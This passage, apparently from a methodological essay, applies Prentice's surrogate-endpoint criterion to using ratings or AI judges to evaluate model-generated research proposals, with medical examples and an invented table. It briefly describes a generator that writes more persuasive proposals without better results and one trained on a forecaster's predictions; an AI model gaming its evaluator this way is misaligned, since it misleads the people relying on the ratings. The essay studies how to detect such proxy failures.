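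Prentice's main condition is that, once the surrogate is known, the treatment provides no further information about the true outcome. The surrogate must also be informative about that outcome. Prentice writes these conditions in terms of disease rates over time. In a simpler notation, with *Y* for the true outcome, *S* for the surrogate and *G* for the treatment, they are

$$P(Y \mid S, G) = P(Y \mid S) \qquad \text{and} \qquad P(Y \mid S) \neq P(Y)$$

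One of Prentice's examples is breast cancer screening, where a diagnosis of advanced cancer is the surrogate for death from the disease. The main condition requires that women with such a diagnosis have the same death rate whether or not they were screened, and that the same is true of women without one. If screening also saved lives among women whose cancer was already advanced, counting advanced cancers would miss that benefit.

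A surrogate can therefore be valid for one treatment and not for another. Prentice points out that blood pressure may be a suitable surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol-lowering drugs.

Cholesterol later provided an example of the danger. Statins lower both cholesterol and the rate of heart attacks and strokes, as Baker and Kramer (2003) describe in *A perfect correlate does not a surrogate make*. Combined hormone therapy after the menopause also lowers cholesterol, and many researchers expected it to protect the heart. A randomised trial found that it increased cardiac events, presumably because it also affects the heart in some other way.

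Baker and Kramer also show that even a perfect correlation within each treatment group can lead to the wrong conclusion about the treatment. The same can happen when a laboratory replaces the model that writes its proposals. In the invented example below, the ratings within each group are perfectly correlated with accuracy:

| | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old generator: rating | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
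| Old generator: accuracy (%) | 51 | 52 | 53 | 52 |
| New generator: rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| New generator: accuracy (%) | 49 | 50 | 51 | 50 |

The new generator's designs have higher ratings on average but lower accuracy. In Prentice's terms, *G* is the generator, and the condition fails because a design rated 4 reaches 53 per cent if it comes from the old generator and 50 per cent if it comes from the new one. The new generator might write more persuasive proposals without designing better models. A straight line fitted to the old designs would overestimate each new design's accuracy by three points. The check in Causal Judge Evaluation is meant to catch this kind of error, but it can do so only if the laboratory runs some of the new designs.

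Something similar probably happened in the execution study by Si and colleagues, where human reviewers overrated the language model's ideas but not the experts'. The change can also be gradual, as in the study by Lin and colleagues, where the generator trained on the forecaster's predictions.

*Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls Prentice's condition a very high and probably unrealistic standard, and Molenberghs and colleagues (2002) note that it is hard to verify. Landesberg and Narayan need only a weaker condition, that the errors average to zero for each system. This is easier to test and enough for comparing average quality, though not for comparing individual candidates.

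A laboratory that has used several generators can also check whether the generators with higher average ratings had better average results. Medical researchers make the same kind of comparison across many trials of different treatments. *Surrogacy Beyond Prognosis* reports that candidate surrogates usually predict outcomes for individual patients but less often for whole trials. But the approach needs a lot of data, and few laboratories will have measured proposals from more than a handful of generators.

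One disappointing comparison doesn't prove that a judge is invalid, because measured outcomes can be too few or too noisy to show a real difference. *Evaluating the basis for use of advanced stage as a surrogate endpoint* simulated screening trials with a valid surrogate and found a significant effect on the surrogate in 76 per cent of them, but on deaths in only 37 per cent. If a new generator gets clearly higher ratings but its first 20 designs perform no better than the old ones, the laboratory should check the interval around the difference before rejecting the judge.

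Changing the task requires new measurements for the same reason that changing the generator does. A new judge is less expensive to test, because it can rate candidates that the laboratory has already measured, provided that it could not have seen the results. The test is still necessary, since an upgrade may help with one task and not another. When Yang and colleagues replaced Qwen3 1.7B with the 32B version, accuracy rose from 46 to 68 per cent on one set of paired answers but fell from 78 to 77 per cent on another.
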